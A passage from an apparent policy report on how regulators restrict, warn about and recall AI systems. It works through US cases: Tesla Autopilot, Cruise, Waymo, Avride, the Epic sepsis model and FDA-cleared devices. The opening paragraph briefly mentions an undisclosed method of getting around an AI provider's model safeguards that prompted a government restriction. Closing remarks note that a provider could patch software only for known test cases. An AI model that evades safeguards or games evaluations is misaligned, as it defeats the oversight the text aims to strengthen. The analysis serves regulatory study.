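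A targeted restriction fails if the provider can't separate the affected users from the rest. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). That cut off the cyber-defenders to whom it had given the less restricted version. The government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding, and Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter to block the method. Before issuing a restriction, an authority should therefore ask whether the provider can carry it out as written.

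Perez also examined 40 laws and other instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when operation may resume. An authority can partly fill this gap by stating in its own order when a restriction will end. For the triage system, that could be once a new version has identified at least 90% of urgent patients over 75 in a test on fresh records.

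Stopping systems too rarely may be the more common mistake. Perez found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents of AI harm. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms. Two language models classified the incidents using a protocol Perez fixed in advance. The 80% figure describes recorded harms and can't show how often a stop would have helped more than it hurt.

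### Too many warnings

If every warning went out at exactly the 9% threshold, ten out of eleven would be false. Hospitals would soon stop reading them, and a warning about a real danger would then prevent much less harm. The authority should include this lost protection in C. If each false warning makes hospitals less attentive and so adds an expected €1 million in later harm, C rises to €3 million and the threshold to 13%.

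Sending fewer warnings to each hospital helps more than raising the threshold for issuing them. An authority that keeps a list of which hospital runs which version can write only to those affected. It can also grade its warnings, for example as "act today", "check this month" and "for information", and reserve the first grade for perhaps a few cases a year. Publishing how many warnings in each grade proved right would give hospitals a reason to trust the top grade and would show if the authority overused it.

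### What to put in a warning

The General Product Safety Regulation requires a recall notice for a consumer product to carry the headline "Product safety recall", identify the product, describe the hazard, tell people to stop using the product immediately, and explain what remedy they can get and where to ask questions. Companies may not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or by saying that nobody has reported an accident.

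These rules do not cover software sold only to hospitals, but most of them would improve an AI warning. The exception is the ban on soothing words. It makes sense for a product that somebody has already found dangerous, but an authority that warns before it has proof has to admit its uncertainty, or it will mislead the hospitals. The instruction to stop using the product would also be wrong for the triage system, as the table above shows. A better notice might read:

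"Version 4.2 may give too low a priority to patients over 75. In records from three hospitals, it identified about 70% of urgent patients in this group, compared with 95% of urgent younger patients. We are still checking the cause. Until further notice, have a nurse assess every patient over 75 without the score. Continue to use the system for younger patients. We will write again by 20 March."

Consumer law also requires companies to contact every affected customer they can identify and to use their customer data to do so. The people at risk from an AI system are often not the customers, so hospitals should check whether the system gave a low score to any older patients who are still waiting or whom staff recently sent home. The usual remedies of repair, replacement or a refund do not correct decisions that the software has already influenced. After a warning about a recruitment system,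 an authority should ask employers to reconsider the applicants the system rejected. This may be possible for last month's vacancies but is unlikely to be for last year's.

### Updating and withdrawing a warning

Authorities must tell the Commission when they change or withdraw a measure they have notified, and the Commission then corrects the entry in Safety Gate. A country can also ask the Commission to remove its alert if it can justify the removal. Ten years after publication, an alert moves to a public archive.

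An expiry date would be useful on a warning issued before a deficiency is proven. If the notice about the triage system lapsed after 30 days, officials would have to review the evidence again to renew it. They can use the formula to decide whether to do so. If the probability of a deficiency was 25% and the second test finds nothing, the probability falls to about 7%. This is below the 9% threshold, so the authority should normally withdraw the notice.

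The authority should send the withdrawal to everyone who received the warning and give the reason. Hospitals need to know whether to update because version 4.3 corrects the fault, or whether version 4.2 was sound all along because the authority's first result came from wrong diagnosis codes. If the authority only deletes the warning from its website, some hospitals will go on working around a fault that doesn't exist.

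### When a warning is wrong

The leading case on mistaken warnings is *AGM-COS.MET* (C-470/03), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2007. An Italian company sold vehicle lifts in Finland with a declaration that they met EU safety rules. A Finnish ministry official said on television that the lifts did not meet the relevant standard and could be dangerous. The company sued the state and the official for lost sales.

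The Court held that a state answers for an official's statements if the audience can reasonably suppose the official is speaking with the authority of the office. EU law presumed that the lifts complied, so calling them dangerous could obstruct their free movement between member states. Neither the protection of health nor the official's freedom of expression justified the statements. The breach was serious enough to make the state liable for the damage it caused. EU law also allowed, but did not require, Finland to hold the official personally liable.

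The ruling doesn't require an authority to have proof before it warns anybody. The machinery rules had a procedure for restricting dangerous machines and informing the Commission, and the official's remarks on television were no substitute for it. For AI, the comparable procedures are in Articles 79 and 82 and the 2019 regulation, which requires authorities to state the exact grounds for any measure. The risk of liability will be greatest for systems that are presumed to conform, but no standard on accuracy gives that presumption yet.

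A state can't pass responsibility to the Commission by using Safety Gate, because the Commission accepts no liability for the accuracy of what national authorities report. Compensation moves a loss from the provider to taxpayers without reducing it, so officials who have already counted the provider's lost sales in C should not add the damages.

The authority can lower the risk by stating only findings that its files support, such as "The system identified 70% of urgent patients over 75 in records from three hospitals." It should not call the system illegal until it has heard the provider and finished the evaluation, because that is a legal conclusion. If a journalist calls before then, the official who answers should read out the published notice and add nothing.

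## How well monitoring has worked for automated vehicles and medical AI

Nobody can yet judge how well authorities monitor high-risk AI under the AI Act, because its main requirements do not apply until December 2027. US regulators have overseen driver-assistance software and AI medical devices for much longer, so their cases are the best available evidence of what reports, investigations and recalls can achieve.

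### The US crash-reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report certain crashes. Until then, few companies had told it about crashes promptly, and what companies reported varied widely, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

The order covers two kinds of technology. Level 2 driver assistance steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A company must report a crash if either system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without this window, a company could leave out crashes in which the software handed back control at the last moment.

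NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment came within weeks. The second, in May 2023, partly wrote down procedures that NHTSA already required in practice, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The third, which has applied since June 2025, gives companies five days instead of one to send a first report of a serious crash. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Robotaxi companies also report less serious crashes monthly, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

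The American duty to report begins when a company hears of an alleged crash, even if it hears from a newspaper or doubts the account. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did. The American rule produces many irrelevant reports, but a company can't avoid reporting by deciding that its software was not to blame.

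The resulting figures are a poor basis for comparing companies, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may also report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Even companies with connected cars miss many crashes. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of police-reported crashes set off an airbag, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

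Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential, including the description of what happened. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* that, after a fatal crash on a Missouri motorway, Tesla disclosed that its driver assistance was on but redacted parts of the filing. NHTSA can still read the whole report, but outside researchers looking for a pattern can't see the redacted parts.

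Regulators also have to check that reports arrive on time. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports, some of which Tesla had submitted in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA (2025)).

### Tesla's Autopilot, from the first crash to the recall

Autopilot is Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible. NHTSA had already investigated Tesla's driver assistance once and closed that case in January 2017.

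On 22 January 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit the back of a fire engine parked on a motorway in Culver City, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, found that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot, according to Babst Calland's *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*. More Teslas then hit emergency vehicles or other vehicles at accident scenes, including three in the six weeks from 10 December 2019.

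NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions on 19 April 2021, but said it was not opening a formal investigation (NHTSA, 2021). It opened one on 13 August. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 crashes, which injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked with flashing lights, flares or cones.

During this first stage, called a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA questioned Tesla and 12 other manufacturers and examined 191 crashes closely. It set aside 85 because something else, such as another driver, had caused the crash, or because the evidence was inconclusive. In about half of the other 106, the main problem seemed to be the driver reacting too little or too late.

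NHTSA reasoned that driver misuse can point to a defect if the system's design makes the misuse foreseeable. Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel, so drivers could pass this check without looking at the road. In 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed records, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before impact. In the crashes at emergency scenes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact, though available video showed that the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds. On 8 June 2022, NHTSA moved to the second stage of its investigation, an engineering analysis (NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022)).

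By the end of that stage, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had alleged that Autopilot was on. It excluded 489, again mostly because of missing data or other causes. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |
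| The driver accidentally switched off the steering, and the car left the road | 111 |

For 109 crashes in the first group, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, it had been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and found it an outlier, because it combined weak checks on drivers' attention with "permissive operating capabilities". NHTSA also found that Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from steering. If the driver tried to correct the car's course, the automatic steering resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed by themselves.

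NHTSA presented these findings to Tesla in late 2023. On 12 December Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States, for a software update with stronger warnings. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 with *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, which describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. By then NHTSA had linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

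| Stage | Date | Months since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First crash in the pattern | 22 January 2018 | – |
| Questions to Tesla | 19 April 2021 | 39 |
| Preliminary evaluation | 13 August 2021 | 4 |
| Engineering analysis | 8 June 2022 | 10 |
| Recall | 12 December 2023 | 18 |
| Inquiry into whether the recall worked | 25 April 2024 | 4 |

It took almost six years to get from the first crash to a recall, and more than half of that time passed before NHTSA asked its first questions. It could reasonably have asked them in early 2020, after three similar crashes in six weeks, although it may not have known then that the software was on in all three. The reporting order has made such patterns much easier to see. Of the 467 relevant crashes, 421 appeared in reports under the order or in the press, and only 12 in complaints from car owners. (Some crashes appeared in several sources.)

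The investigation was also slow. Between August 2022 and August 2023, with the engineering analysis already under way, NHTSA counted another 68 frontal crashes, four of them fatal. A letter to every owner in June 2022 would easily have passed the test for warnings, because a needless reminder to watch the road does little harm. It might not have prevented many crashes, since Tesla already told drivers to pay attention, but it could at least have told owners something new by explaining that drivers had crashed with their hands on the wheel.

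### Whether the recall worked, and Tesla's other cases

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into the remedy. It had found 20 crashes in updated cars, and its own tests had raised concerns. Tesla had also made part of the remedy optional and let drivers switch it off again, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The update may have prevented many more crashes, so 20 among two million cars do not show that it failed. NHTSA therefore gave Tesla until 1 July 2024 to provide data comparing cars before and after the update (The Washington Times (2024)).

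The furthest along of NHTSA's newer Tesla cases concerns Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also requires an attentive driver. Tesla recalled that system in February 2023 because it could drive through stop signs without fully stopping, among other faults. NHTSA is now examining its robustness, specifically whether the software fails to warn drivers when sun glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras. Electrek reports that the case covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and has reached the engineering analysis stage.

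In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in this case, including one for material about an internal document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Tesla had removed radar from its cars in 2021 and relied on cameras instead. The document could show whether Tesla's engineers knew of the weakness, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report. Inspectors will usually need such internal documents, as well as test results, to find out what a company knew.

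Other cases have ended without a recall. On 2 July 2026 NHTSA closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas. It cited a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). It also closed a case about Smart Summon, which lets owners call a parked car, after Tesla had issued six software updates, but explicitly did not rule out a defect. Stating that a defect has not been ruled out is an honest way to close a case when incidents are few and mild, and other authorities could copy the wording.

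NHTSA now starts some cases much sooner. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, and NHTSA opened an audit of their safety certification the same day (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). In October it took up a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, 16 days after receiving it. The petition's evidence was three video links, and there had been no crashes (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

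### Cruise and the missing part of the video

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

The next day, Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

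Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had meant to play all of it but had internet problems, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

The DMV acted very quickly, 22 days after the crash, but it learned the most important fact from another agency. An authority should specify the period that a recording must cover, for example from one minute before a crash until the car's final stop, and take a copy instead of watching it on the company's screen. It should also compare the company's account with information from police, hospitals and other regulators.

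### Recalls of robotaxis in 2026

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, issued two recalls on the same day in November 2026, covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some cars had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and others had driven into closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. In late November, Waymo had no final fix for the freeway fault, so it was keeping the cars off freeways.

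California had barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways a few days earlier. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Restricting the cars to ordinary streets was better targeted than banning them entirely, because it removed the known danger and left the rest of the service running.

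Waymo had already tried to solve the problem in June, when it recalled thousands of cars after some drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The police recall also followed a July warning from the head of NHTSA, who told the whole industry to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026).

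Another Waymo case shows why remedies need checking. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company updated its software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo had reported no collisions, so the crash-reporting order would not have revealed the fault. Cameras on the Austin school district's buses gave the regulator evidence that was independent of the company.

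A case against Avride, a smaller company, moved much faster than the one against Autopilot. NHTSA opened it on 6 May 2026, after 16 crashes in Texas in which cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to stop for obstacles. NHTSA received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles on 20 August, 106 days later, and Avride was to update its whole fleet by the end of that month (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*). Tesla's recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened the Autopilot case. The reporting order partly explains the difference, but Avride's case was also simpler because the fleet was tiny and NHTSA did not have to show that a design encouraged millions of private owners to stop paying attention.

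### Reports and recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA has collected reports on faulty medical devices for decades, but they contain little about AI. The study that found many user errors among reports on a blood glucose monitor covered 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. It found only 943 reports linked to them, nearly all about a handful of products. Most of the other devices may work well, but faults may also go unreported, because a doctor who misses a tumour may never suspect the software that failed to mark it.

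The report form makes this worse. It has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths, but none for drift or for software that gives different answers to nearly identical inputs. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the hospital's cancer-detection software then misses more tumours. The software is running as designed, so staff may not consider this a malfunction. If they do report it, it will be listed as a malfunction, and an official searching for cases of drift won't be able to distinguish it from the others.

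Recalls give a somewhat better picture. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalled devices were more likely to have had no clinical testing.

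Such early recalls suggest faults that better testing before sale could have caught. But many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall, so the figure can't show that drift is rare. With such a report form, recalls for drift would be rare even if drift were common.

Few manufacturers seem to have been looking for drift. Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools had a surveillance plan. This matches the result of *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, a 2024 review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues. The review relied on the FDA's public summaries, so some manufacturers may have had plans that they did not publish, though hospitals can't consider unpublished plans when choosing between products.

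### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis prediction model from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. Hospitals could switch it on without FDA review. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but outsiders had published almost nothing about how well the model worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis during 2,552 of these stays.

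| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | 33% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% |
| Share of all stays with an alert | 18% |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for almost one patient in five. It caught only 183 patients whom doctors had not started treating in time. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model before using it. This is a fair point about the alert threshold, but changing that does not affect the AUROC, which was also far below Epic's own figure.

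Part of the gap arose because Epic had developed the model using a definition of sepsis that depended partly on billing codes and on when doctors began treatment. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using about 77,000 stays at the same hospital. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to little better than chance when they counted only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. A regulator that checked only the whole-stay figure would have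 missed this decline.

In October 2022, sixteen months after the Michigan results, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. That should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital then has its own version, so a result from Michigan no longer applies elsewhere.

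US rules have changed too. In September 2022, the FDA said in guidance that software that warns of sepsis is a medical device. Since January 2025, suppliers of certified health record software have had to tell hospitals how the predictive models they supply were developed and tested, but the US health department proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025. Neither rule requires anyone to repeat the Michigan test at other hospitals.

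### The FDA's work on performance in use

The FDA has begun to ask companies for this kind of evidence, but so far providing it is mostly voluntary. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that encourages manufacturers of AI devices to plan how they will monitor performance after sale. On 30 September 2025 it asked the public how to measure that performance in practice, including which metrics to use, where the data should come from, and how large a decline should trigger a response. The FDA said this request was not guidance.

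In December 2025, the FDA announced a pilot programme called TEMPO. Since January 2026, makers of digital devices for certain chronic conditions have been able to apply to offer their devices before full authorisation, provided they collect data on how the devices perform in real use and share it with the FDA. The pilot could show which measurements are practical. But companies volunteer and the FDA selects among them, so the participants will probably be better at monitoring than the average manufacturer.

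### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Who found the problem | Time until action | Check on the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | Accident investigators and NHTSA | Almost 6 years from first crash to recall | NHTSA, 4 months later |
| Cruise | Another agency told the DMV | 22 days from crash to suspension | The suspension kept driverless cars off the road |
| Avride | NHTSA, from crashes | 106 days from opening the case to recall | None known yet |
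| Waymo and school buses | People outside the company, partly with bus cameras | Before the recall itself | NHTSA, a year after the update |
| Epic sepsis model | Researchers at a hospital that used it | 16 months from publication to new version | Left to hospitals and researchers |

In each of these cases, someone other than the company that made the system was the first to report the problem publicly. Some of these companies may have found and fixed other faults without disclosing them, and those faults would not appear in this list. Still, an authority that waits for providers to report their own deficiencies will probably miss serious ones.

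Vehicle regulators have done better than medical ones mainly because a crash is hard to overlook and often leaves a recording. NHTSA can see from a video that a fire engine was visible for eight seconds. When a sepsis model misses a patient, there is no video to watch, so the Michigan researchers had to review thousands of records. They could do this only because they worked where the records were kept.

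The regulators mostly caught safety problems. They found poor robustness when it led to crashes, as in the cases involving fog and emergency lights, but detected inaccuracy much less reliably. None of these investigations was about explainability itself. The closest problem was in 111 Autopilot crashes, where drivers had switched off the automatic steering without realising it because the car had not made clear enough what it was still doing.

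### What carries over to hiring, credit and benefits

Wrongful rejections by a recruitment system are harder to see than car crashes, so a duty to report visible harm will produce few reports. A numerical threshold could trigger reports instead, as airbag deployment does for crashes. For example, an employer might have to report any month in which at least 200 women and 200 men applied and the share of women the software shortlisted was less than 80% of the share of men. Such a gap would not prove discrimination, just as an airbag deployment does not prove a defect, but the authority would know where to look.

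For benefits decisions, successful appeals are a more direct signal, because an independent person has examined each case. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. When the agency later reviewed 22,427 of its fully automated findings, it found that 93% were wrong. A regulator that received monthly figures on appeals and their outcomes could have intervened much earlier. Many people never appeal, however, so the regulator should also have someone review a random sample of uncontested decisions.

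The crash data lack mileage figures, but authorities can easily avoid a similar gap with software used by lenders and employers, because it counts its own decisions. Authorities should ask lenders and employers from the start for the number of decisions and the number of complaints.

The Autopilot case also shows how a check on human oversight can miss inattention. Tesla measured whether drivers' hands were on the wheel, and drivers kept them there while looking elsewhere. An employer can likewise show that a recruiter clicked "approve" on every shortlist, but that is little evidence that the recruiter would notice a mistake. A better test is to slip some plainly wrong recommendations into the recruiter's queue, without affecting any real applicant, and count how many the recruiter rejects.

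Checking a remedy should be easier for recruitment software than it was for Waymo's vehicles. An authority can submit the same matched applications before and after an update, without waiting a year for new incidents. It should also add new applications each time, because a provider that knows the old ones could fix the software only for those.
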